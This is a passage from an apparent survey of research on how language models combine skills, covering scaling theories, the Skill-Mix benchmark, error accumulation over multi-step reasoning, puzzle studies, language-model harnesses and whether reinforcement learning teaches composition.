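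CRAFT needed no new demonstrations, but it did need another model to label which skill the robot was using at each moment. The method also assumes that the current movement does not depend on later steps of the task. For example, where the robot should grip a cube must not depend on which plate comes next. CRAFT's training also included the instructions for new combinations, though not the movements for carrying them out. The method therefore shows how researchers can make up for missing demonstrations when they know how a task divides into skills, but it does not show that a model would learn that division from the four matching tasks alone.

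## Predicting skill combinations from model scale

Researchers can choose which skill combinations appear in a robot's demonstrations, but not which appear in trillions of tokens of text. They have therefore proposed several theories to predict how many skills a language model can combine, based on quantities its developers know, such as its size, its loss and the amount of training data.

### From lower loss to larger combinations

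Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. A law for the Chinchilla family of models gives the loss for N parameters and D training tokens:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

No model can get its loss below 1.61, because writers often have several reasonable choices for the next word. Any loss above that is excess loss. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has an excess loss of 0.25. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens lowers the total loss by only 7%, from 1.86 to 1.73, but halves the excess.

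Arora and Goyal interpret excess loss as misunderstanding. Their example is Terry Winograd's sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers know who feared violence. A model that considers both groups equally likely has a loss of ln 2 on that question, all of it excess. The theory makes three main assumptions:

1. Understanding a text takes k skills, which are a random draw from the full list of skills.
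2. Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text, and its average loss on them closely tracks its excess loss.
3. Excess loss on new texts falls with scale as the law describes.

The skill graph connects each text to its k skills. A model's competence on a skill is the share of that skill's texts that the model understands. A misunderstood text counts against all its skills, even if only one of them caused the mistake. Arora and Goyal count a text as misunderstood if the loss on its questions is at least 0.5, so an average loss of 0.05 means the model misunderstands at most 10% of texts.

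The model might still fail on nearly every text that needs irony. But it cannot do badly on a large share of the skills, because any tenth of the texts involves a broad mix of them. If the model misunderstands a share θ of texts, its error rate exceeds bθ on at most a share a of the skills, provided that

H(θ) < kθ · [ab ln b + (1 − ab) ln((1 − ab)/(1 − a))]

where H(θ) = −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ). With θ = 0.1, k = 8 and a = 0.2, the condition holds for b = 3.1. The model's error rate is then at most 31% on at least 80% of the skills. If each text needs 16 skills instead of eight, the limit falls to about 24%. The theory therefore predicts that, at the same loss, a model gains more skills from more complex text.

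The same theorem extends from single skills to pairs. Suppose a tenfold increase in parameters and data reduces the share of misunderstood texts from 10% to 5%. If texts are joined at random, two at a time, and a joined text counts as misunderstood when the model misunderstands either half, then about 10% of joined texts are misunderstood, since 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Taking one skill from each half gives k random skill pairs per joined text, so the limit that applied to single skills in the smaller model applies to pairs in the larger one.

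| Parameters and data | Texts misunderstood | Size of skill set | Joined texts misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting point | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 10 times | 5% | 2 | 9.8% |
| 100 times | 2.5% | 4 | 9.6% |
| 1,000 times | 1.25% | 8 | 9.6% |

Each tenfold increase in parameters and training tokens thus doubles the size of the skill sets that a model can handle. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each doubling requires about 100 times as much computation. In an example from Arora and Goyal, a model that is good at 10,000 individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens becomes good at most sets of eight skills after 10 trillion. There are 10³² ordered sets of eight, so the training data cannot have included most of them.

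However, the theory assumes much of the generalisation it seems to explain. If new texts combine skills at random and a model's loss on them is low, the model can already handle new combinations. Arora and Goyal deliberately rely on the scaling law instead of analysing how training produces this ability. The doubling result is also weaker evidence of composition than it appears, because a model can process two joined texts without using their skills together. For example, it can recognise irony in one text and apply basic physics in the other.

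### Skills in order of usefulness

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) predicts instead that scale adds skills in order of usefulness, starting with the most useful. In the paper's model, these skills, called quanta, are all-or-nothing. The nth most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to n^−(α+1), and a network that has learned the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to n^−α.

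If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many skills. Adding data helps less, because each further skill is rarer than the last. If every skill needs the same number of examples, ten times as much data multiplies the number of skills learned by 10^(1/(α+1)), or 5.2 for α = 0.4.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 parity tasks whose frequencies followed the formula with α = 0.4. The networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from real text is weaker. In Pythia, a family of language models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, so either predicting one token uses several skills, or the skills are not all-or-nothing. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is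 discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* reports that the quanta model predicts well how loss changes with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps.

The quanta model treats skills as independent and has no separate step for combining them. If combining skills requires no extra learning, a composed task becomes possible once the network has learned the least useful skill the task requires. Performance should then rise sharply if the necessary skills are close together in the order of usefulness.

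### Prerequisites and connected skills

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, propose a model in which skills have prerequisites. The network first learns concepts from texts, and it can learn a concept from a text only when it has already learned all the other concepts in that text. It gains an advanced skill when it has learned at least one related concept and all the prerequisite skills from the level below.

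Two skills become linked when enough pairs of their concepts occur together in texts and the network has the prerequisites for both. The crucial assumption is that if training links skill A with B and B with C, the network can also combine A with C.

Under this assumption, very few combinations can be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 skills at one level, with c links per skill on average. The share γ of skills in the largest connected group is approximately the solution of

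γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

When c is below 1, γ is close to zero. It reaches 58% at c = 1.5, 80% at c = 2 and 94% at c = 3. Even three links per skill connect only 1,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or 0.3%. A task that needs five skills succeeds with probability at least γ⁵, which is 7%, 32% and 74% at these three values of c. More training therefore has little effect until c passes 1, and then many combinations become possible at once.

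When a task needs some skills from low levels and others from much higher ones, accuracy rises, levels off and rises again as the model scales. A plateau therefore does not necessarily mean that further scaling is useless. Nayak and Varshney show this with parameter values they chose, so their curves illustrate a possibility rather than forecast any particular model's progress.

The assumption about chains is hard to reconcile with the experiments on coverage. Connected examples were enough to fill in the café's price list because its rule was addition. Networks that had to find the rule themselves usually needed far more than 0.3% of the combinations.

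The three theories make different predictions about growth:

| | Skill graph | Quanta | Prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of greater scale | larger skill sets | more skills, in order of usefulness | many combinations at one level, once enough skills are linked |
| Typical progress | gradual | abrupt for each skill, smooth on average | abrupt, possibly with plateaus |
| Skills learned early | frequent ones | the most useful ones | ones with few prerequisites |

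Language models usually learn simple tasks before composed ones, but this order does not settle the disagreement, because simple skills tend to be both common in text and prerequisites for others. A more direct test is to ask models of different sizes to combine more and more skills.

### Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) is such a test, built from 101 language skills and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so it probably appears in a language model's training data. For each question, a program randomly picks k skills and one topic. The model receives definitions and examples of the skills and has to write a text of at most k − 1 sentences that uses all of them. It can then revise its answer.

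In one question, GPT-4 had to write a text about duelling that used a metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is usually true to a particular case). It wrote as a duellist whose victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". The duellist claims to be nimble, like most others of his reputation, and says that only uneven ground could defeat him. The first version was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check it.

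The model writes three texts for each combination of k skills. Each text can earn k + 3 points: one for each skill, and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and being short enough. GPT-4 grades each text three times, and the majority decides each point. The main score is the share of combinations for which at least one of the three texts gets full marks. In a stricter version, Yu and colleagues removed 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name.

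| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, stricter version | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 22% | 5% | 2% | not tested | not tested |
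| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The LLaMA-2 models offer the best comparison of size because they share their training data and methods. The larger models did better at combining two skills, but all three models scored close to zero when combining three or more skills. These scores are too low to test whether the number of skills a model can combine doubles as predicted.

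Part of the steep decline comes from requiring full marks. From k = 2 to k = 6, GPT-4's full-mark score fell from 94% to 29%, but its average share of skill points, among texts that met the other three requirements, fell only from 96% to 84%. Schaeffer and colleagues traced similar jumps to all-or-nothing metrics.

Skill-Mix also ranked some models differently from popular leaderboards. Falcon-180B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2 70B on Hugging Face's leaderboard but generally did worse on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers trained some models to do well on the leaderboards, at the expense of more general language skills.

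### Could GPT-4 have recalled the answers?

Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-4 was a "stochastic parrot", a critical term for a language model that only repeats patterns from its training text. They estimated how often a suitable text could already have existed. If a sentence or short passage shows a given skill with probability p_s and concerns a given topic with probability p_t, and all of these are independent, then a corpus of L sentences contains about

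p_s^k · p_t · L

texts for each combination of k skills and a topic. After removing common skills, Yu and colleagues put upper limits of 0.0144 on p_s, 0.0022 on p_t and 50 billion on L, using a public collection of training text called RedPajama. For k = 5, these limits give 0.07 texts per combination, so at most 7% of the combinations occur in the corpus. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least two-fifths of its successes would have to be new. For k = 6, the comparison is 0.1% with 8%, and nearly all the successes would be new.

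The argument does not guarantee this for smaller combinations. For k = 4, the same formula gives 4.7 texts per combination, so the corpus could contain every combination. GPT-4's score of 48% at k = 4 therefore does not prove that it produced combinations absent from the corpus.

Even at k = 5, the margin is narrow. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and a corpus less than twice as large as assumed would raise the limit from 7% to 12%. The score is also based on at most 100 combinations, so chance could account for much of the difference. At k = 6, the corpus would have to be about 80 times as large as assumed, which makes that result far more convincing.

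The independence assumption is a more serious problem at k = 6. Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills. If some skills tend to occur together in, say, political speeches, the corpus could contain many more large combinations than the formula allows.

The argument also applies only to whole combinations. GPT-4 could join a familiar metaphor from one text with a familiar fallacy from another. The result would still be a new combination of known skills, but it would require less originality than "beyond stochastic parrots" might suggest.

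Grading errors could also undermine the result. At k = 6, wrongly giving full marks to 8% of the combinations would account for GPT-4's entire score. When LLaMA-2 70B did the grading, its own score at k = 3 was 47% instead of 2%, and GPT-4's score at k = 5 was 63% instead of 36%. Yu and colleagues found that graders favoured models from their own family, although this bias was smaller for GPT models.

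Human graders did not provide a reliable standard either. Five language researchers graded five of GPT-4's texts, and their marks differed from one another about as much as GPT-4's marks differed from their average. They were also stricter than GPT-4 about whether a text made sense. GPT-4's grades are therefore reasonable for broad comparisons, but small differences at high k mean little.

### Training on two or three skills

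Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, used Skill-Mix to test whether smaller models could learn to combine skills. They had GPT-4 write about 25,000 texts that each used one, two or three skills, and kept the 13,957 that got full marks. The skills in the two- and three-skill texts came from a set of 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48 skills, such as logical reasoning and common sense, appeared in training only on their own.

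Here are the results for LLaMA-2 13B on combinations of those 48 skills:

| Training texts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| one skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| one or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| one to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Training on single skills taught the model to use them but hardly helped it combine three or more. Training on examples that combined other skills helped much more. Practice with the test format cannot alone explain these gains, because training on single skills provided that practice too. The fine-tuning data contained no combinations of these 48 skills, although some may have appeared in the pretraining data. Mistral 7B improved similarly, from 8% to 49% at k = 3 and from 1% to 26% at k = 4.

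Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a "meta-skill" for combining skills. They note that their result goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers sets no larger than the number of skills in a training text. But success became rare as k increased. They acknowledge that the held-out skills were closely related to the training skills, and they did not repeat the training with different random starting points.

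The experiment supports the prediction that complex text is better for learning skills. The model did better when trained on 8,000 texts, some of which combined three skills, than when trained on about 10,000 texts that combined at most two. On combinations drawn from all 101 skills, it scored 30% rather than 17% at k = 3, and 11% rather than 1% at k = 4.

Because GPT-4 had written the training texts and also graded the answers, it might have favoured models that imitated its style. Zhao and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus grade the answers again. Training produced a large gain with either grader. On combinations from all 101 skills, the score at k = 3 rose from 7% to 57% when Claude graded and from 2% to 33% when GPT-4 graded.

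### Choosing combinations from a taxonomy

Choosing skills at random can produce unnatural combinations. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) organise skills into a tree based on how often they occur together in existing instructions. Their method, STEPS, builds each combination by repeatedly adding the skill that gives the most new information about the tree's structure, starting with nearby skills in the tree and then moving further away. A language model then writes a task that needs all the chosen skills.

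Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on 4,000 of these examples and tested them on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The version of Llama 3 8B without earlier instruction training scored 23.0 after this training, compared with 19.7 after training on random combinations. Among models that already had instruction training, random combinations lowered scores in all three families tested. STEPS raised Llama's score from 34.2 to 36.3, but raised Qwen's and Mistral's by less than half a point. Removing the preference for related skills reduced Llama's score to 29.3, which suggests that variety helps only if the skills make sense together.

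WildBench does not hold out particular skill combinations, so these gains could come from better examples rather than better composition. Zhao's experiment is the stronger test in this respect.

Wei and colleagues also tested newer models on SkillBench, a set of tasks they made with STEPS. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 8.7 out of 10 with two skills to 8.2 with seven, DeepSeek-V3.2's from 8.4 to 8.0 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 7.9 to 6.8. These declines look small compared with GPT-4's on Skill-Mix, but the tasks are different and SkillBench does not require full marks. Qwen2.5 7B, a much weaker model, scored 5.2 with two skills and with six. Since extra skills made so little difference even to a weak model, SkillBench may not be measuring the difficulty of combining them.

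## Writing out intermediate steps, and how errors accumulate

When a transformer writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the next step starts again from the first layer. A chain of 40 string operations therefore needs 40 written results but no more layers than a single operation. The maximum composition depth then depends on how much the model can write and how reliably it carries out each step.

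### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single transformer layer cannot reliably compose two functions if the functions are large enough. In their example, the prompt lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. Suppose each list has n entries, and the layer has H attention heads, each of which outputs d numbers with p bits of precision. The layer must give some wrong answers if

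H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The proof compares the amount of information in the list of professions with the amount the layer can extract. There are nⁿ possible lists, so specifying one takes n log₂ n bits. An attention head computes a weighted average over the prompt, so it can collect only d weighted totals and one total weight from the list. It collects these at the position of "John" while still looking up his mother, so it cannot yet pick out her profession. If these numbers hold fewer bits than the list, two different lists can produce the same numbers, and the layer will get some question about one of them wrong.

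With 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16-bit precision, the layer can collect 12 × (64 + 1) × 16 = 12,480 bits. A random list of about 1,220 entries contains more than that. The guaranteed minimum error rate is R/(3n log₂ n), where n is the number of entries and R is the number of bits the layer cannot collect. This minimum is 14% for 2,000 entries and never exceeds one third.

The theorem does not cover networks with several layers, because a second layer can look up the profession after the first has found the mother. It also does not cover short lists or facts that a model stores in its weights. The difficulty it identifies is not specific to composition. Peng and colleagues note that the same proof applies to a single question, such as where Einstein was born, if the answer must appear at a final token that does not contain his name.

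*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends this kind of result to any fixed number of layers, L. To compose L functions in sequence, an L-layer network needs a width that grows as a power of the input length, but adding one layer makes the task exponentially easier. The paper also proves that chain of thought makes one task exponentially easier. These results apply as inputs grow without limit, so they do not explain why a model with dozens of layers fails a particular two-step question.

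Writing out intermediate steps lets a model use fewer layers, but it has to generate more text. Peng and colleagues showed that when a single layer has to apply a function many times in a row, the chain of thought it needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)).

### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability r, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of completing n steps is rⁿ:

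| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a model makes errors a tenth as often at each step, it can complete chains about ten times as long with the same success rate. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it would more than double the success rate on 100-step problems.

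Average per-step reliability can be misleading if some problems are harder than others. If a model never makes a mistake on half of the problems and has a 2% error rate per step on the rest, its average reliability is 99%. But it completes 57% of the 100-step problems, compared with the 37% it would complete if the error rate were 1% per step on every problem.

Correcting errors changes the result much more. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, analysed a process in which a correct intermediate result leads to a wrong one with probability ε, and a wrong one leads back to a correct one with probability c. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

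sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

which settles at c/(c + ε). With ε = 1% and c = 9%, the chance of being right is about 90% after 100 steps and still 90% after 1,000. Dziri and colleagues treat c as an upper limit and assume that it is far smaller than ε, because a calculation that starts from a wrong number rarely reaches the right answer by luck. Their conclusion that success decays almost to zero therefore depends on the model not checking its work. A model that rereads its steps and repairs the mistakes it finds can have a much larger c.

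A model can also catch errors before it builds on them. If a check catches 90% of wrong steps and the model redoes those steps, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%. This assumes that the check accepts every correct step and that a second attempt is as reliable as the first. A model that has misunderstood a rule may repeat the mistake on every attempt and miss it when checking.

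### Multiplication in *Faith and Fate*

Dziri and colleagues asked whether 2023 language models followed general procedures or recalled familiar pieces of calculation. They represented each problem as a computation graph, with a node for each intermediate value and arrows leading to it from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, and 7 × 4 + 6 = 34. Writing 34 before the 3 from 63 gives 343. The reasoning depth is the length of the longest path through the graph.

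GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. Accuracy was almost perfect on the smallest problems and fell to nearly zero on the largest, which had up to five digits in each number. The researchers found the same decline on logic puzzles and on the task of finding the largest possible sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training on written-out steps produced the same pattern. Writing out steps removes the limit set by the number of layers, but it does not ensure that a model learns the steps in a form that works for longer problems.

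Much longer training did not help either, and Dziri and colleagues reported no grokking. This is weak evidence against grokking, because their longest run, which cost $50,000, made only 60 passes through the data. The best-known grokking experiment made far more, though it did not test problems larger than those in training.

Dziri and colleagues proposed that transformers match parts of a problem to similar parts of training problems, a process they call linearised subgraph matching. In support, they found that partial calculations from test problems the models solved correctly had appeared more often in training than those from problems they got wrong. Models also learned surface patterns. The last digit of 347 × 589 depends only on 7 × 9, so a model can get that digit right without doing the rest of the multiplication. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size absent from training,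 82.3% of the correct final answers followed at least one error in the written steps.

The 82.3% is good evidence that the models often did not get their answers from the steps they wrote. The frequency comparison is less conclusive, since common partial calculations may also be easier. Reusing a familiar calculation is also part of composition, as when a person recalls that 7 × 9 is 63. Dziri and colleagues make the stronger claim that the models relied on larger memorised pieces because they could not join small ones reliably. Their error analysis supports this. The models usually got single steps right near the start of the graph, but almost no results deep in the graph were correct all the way back to the input.

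### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Reasoning models, which are trained with RL to write long chains of thought, are the obvious candidates to do better. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of adjustable size. In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving the whole stack takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A simulator checked every move in the models' solutions.

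On small puzzles, models without long reasoning matched or outperformed reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but almost never with eight (255 moves).

A constant error rate per move cannot explain such a steep drop. If the model solved five disks 95% of the time, the formula rⁿ predicts that it would solve eight disks 0.95^(255/31) = 66% of the time. Either it made errors more often as the puzzle grew, or it changed its approach. The position of the first error also varied in a way the formula does not predict. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with 12.

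Two other results surprised Shojaee and colleagues. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their output limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help, even though the models then only had to carry it out.

The number of moves was a poor predictor of difficulty across puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude failed the version with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few solutions to larger versions because these are rare on the web.

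### Objections to the puzzles

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the tests did not separate the ability to reason from the ability to produce a very long answer. It also objects that some puzzles were impossible and that solution length does not measure difficulty.

The objection about length is convincing for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens at an assumed ten tokens per move. The prompt required complete lists of moves in both the reasoning and the answer, so even a perfect solution would take about 82,000 tokens, over the 64,000 limit. But by the same estimate, eight disks need only about 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also reply that the first error with eight disks came after around 40 of the 255 moves, long before the model could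 reach the limit.

They accepted part of the objection about River Crossing. In a revised version, they kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, because larger ones need a bigger boat. The failures with three pairs remain. They also tested whether random sampling, which normally selects each token of a model's output, caused the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 already failed at eight disks with sampling off, whereas with it on, the model solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

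The two sides also disagree about what should count as a solution. The *Comment* recommends allowing other forms of answer, such as a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, to separate understanding an algorithm from executing it. Shojaee and colleagues exclude such tools because they want to measure whether the model itself can carry out a long series of logical steps. They found that giving models the procedure did not help, which suggests that execution was the main limit. The puzzles are therefore better evidence about reliability over many steps than about whether the models understood how the steps combine.

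All the tested models date from early 2025, and the puzzle sizes at which they failed are not limits on later models. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games also require long series of dependent moves, suggest considerable progress. However, players in these games see the result of each move, which makes mistakes easier to notice. The models in the puzzle study had to produce the whole solution before the simulator checked it.

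### Learning to compose from written steps

In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined how training on written steps affects composition. They repeated the invented-facts experiment from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, but included the bridge entity in the composed training examples. For instance, given "Imagine", "performer" and "spouse", the network had to write "Lennon" before "Ono".

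The network reached almost perfect accuracy on new pairings of connected facts within about 4,000 training steps, far sooner than without written intermediate steps. It also learned to combine the isolated facts, which the original network never did.

Yao and colleagues describe the process with the formula

P(Y | X) = Σ_C P(C | X) · P(Y | X, C)

where X is the question, C the written steps and Y the answer. Training on written steps teaches the network both factors, namely how to find the bridge entity and how to use it. From this they derive an upper limit on the generalisation error, which is low if both skills carry over to the new questions. An upper limit cannot prove that a network without written steps must fail, so the evidence for that comes from the experiment.

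Their analysis of the network's activity helps to explain the success. When "Lennon" is part of the input, the network can look up his spouse from the first layer onwards, as it does for a question about a single fact. So it no longer needs another copy of that fact in its upper layers. Two layers were enough to learn the task.

The network was largely unaffected by training examples in which only the second step was wrong, as long as these made up less than 20% of the total. Errors in both steps did much more damage, even at rates of 5% or 10%. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant skills are easy to identify among invented facts but much harder to define in real problems.

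### When simpler examples make things worse

Showing a model examples of separate skills in a prompt can lower its accuracy on problems that combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* tested 12 models on nine tasks with made-up notation. In one task, an asterisk means replacing words with their opposites and a hash sign means swapping their order, so the answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The prompt contained examples of each operation alone and of both together, in random order.

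Accuracy on the combined task generally rose with more examples of that task but fell with more examples of the separate operations. The average accuracy of Llama-13B fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and did so more often as examples of that operation became more common. They seemed to rely on examples with similar symbols instead of working out how the symbols combined.

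Adding the intermediate result to the combined examples did not reliably help, because a model could still apply an operation at the wrong step. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote the separate examples as incomplete versions of the combined task, with special marks for the missing steps. Least-to-most prompting, which solved almost all of SCAN, also made the place of each step explicit. Written steps therefore seem to help most when the examples show where each skill belongs, although the researchers tested their method only on this small set of tasks.

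### Programs that call a language model

A program can do part of the work of combining steps. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies Recursive Language Models (RLMs), which keep a long text outside the model's context. The main model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a language model on each piece and combines the answers. For example, to find the most common type of question in a long list, the code can send each batch of questions to a model for labelling and then count the labels.

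The main model decides how to divide the problem and writes the program. The program slices, loops and counts, and these operations work the same way for 100 pieces as for 1,000. Model calls handle what the code cannot, such as judging what type of question a sentence is. Zhang and colleagues call a task locally in-distribution if each call receives a problem that the model can already solve, even though the whole task is new.

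After RL training on short tasks, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was tested on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. With the RLM harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance in training. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. On some tasks, such as following links in a graph, a harness without extra model calls also generalised well, because code could do nearly all the work. On tasks that required judging many pieces of text, good generalisation depended on the extra calls.

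The whole system achieves this length generalisation, and much of it comes from loops in ordinary code. The language model has to choose a suitable program and answer the smaller questions reliably. Its ability to choose programs did not carry over well to less similar tasks. After RL on the short tasks, the average score of the stronger Qwen3.8-27B on eight harder benchmarks rose only from 46.1 to 48.5.

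Training on worked examples raised it to 58.5, but the researchers needed Claude Opus 5.5 to help produce those examples. Claude studied a separate portion of each benchmark, proposed a program for solving the benchmark's problems, and built artificial tasks to which the same program applied. The resulting model, RLM-27B, shows that a model can learn to use a suitable decomposition, but it is weaker evidence that the model can discover one for an unfamiliar kind of problem.

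Zhang and colleagues also tested the composition of whole tasks. They selected 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and joined them into random chains of four. The model had to submit the correct answer to each task to receive the next one, with two attempts allowed. If success on each task were independent, the model would have completed at least 0.975⁴ ≈ 90% of the chains. It completed 55.2%, mostly because it worked through all four tasks in one growing context.

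The researchers then trained the model to solve one task and pass the rest to a new copy of the harness, which starts with an empty context:

| Model | Standard harness | Told to pass on the remaining tasks | Trained to pass them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| RLM-27B | 55.2% | 47.2% | 77.5% |

The harness supplied the fresh context and the answer checker caught errors between tasks, but the model had to learn when to hand over the work. Simply telling it to hand over work lowered its success rate. Training the original Qwen model to hand over work also made it worse, probably because it solved individual tasks only 57.7% of the time.

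## Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills

A model that does better on composed tasks after reinforcement learning (RL) may have learned to combine its skills, or it may already have been able to combine them and RL only made it succeed more often. Researchers have argued over these explanations since 2025, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated. The answer affects how developers should divide their effort, because any ability that RL cannot create has to come from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

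### What a reward can reinforce

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An attempt usually earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. With groups of eight, 57% of groups contain at least one success if the model solves the problem one time in ten, but only 0.8% do if it solves the problem one time in 1,000.

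*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* analyses how rewards favour a useful step, such as passing the output of one function to the next. Suppose a share p of attempts contain the step, and these attempts succeed more often than the others by a margin Δ. The step's share among the successful attempts is then higher than p by

p(1 − p)Δ / P(success)

For example, a model might take the step in 10% of its attempts, and succeed 80% of the time with it and 5% without it. It then succeeds in 12.5% of all attempts, and 64% of those successes contain the step. If the model never takes the step, there is nothing to reinforce, so RL has to start from something the model already does occasionally. Researchers disagree about how far RL can take the model from there.

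### The pass@k evidence

The best-known evidence that RL only amplifies existing abilities uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *RL Grokking Recipe* summarises the 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, who found that RL-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but that the base models did as well or better when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL cannot teach a model to produce solutions that its base model could not.

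A small example shows how the lead can reverse. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while the RL-trained model always solves the first and never the second. RL has raised the average single-attempt score from 10% to 50%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the base model has a 99.9% chance of solving each one, while the RL-trained model still solves only the first.

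*What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes work by Karan and Du, who improved a base model's answers without training. They sampled its answers as if the probability of each had been raised to a power α and rescaled. With α = 4, probabilities of 60% and 40% for two answers would become 84% and 16%. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, their results were close to those of GRPO. This method cannot produce an answer to which the base model assigns zero probability, so much of the gain from RL on such problems may not require a new ability.

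### Training on pairs of string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that the base models in such comparisons had little to learn from RL because they could already do the tasks. They therefore taught 25 string functions with meaningless names to Llama 3.1 8B. For example, func_15 puts quotation marks around every letter, and func_16 removes repeated letters.

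The model first learned each function separately through rejection fine-tuning, in which a model trains on its own correct solutions. It could see a function's definition while writing these solutions, but the training prompts left the definition out, so it had to remember what each function did. Yuan and colleagues then used RL to train copies of this model on single functions, on pairs such as func_16(func_15(x)), or on both. They tested the copies with functions that the model had learned in the first stage but not practised in RL.

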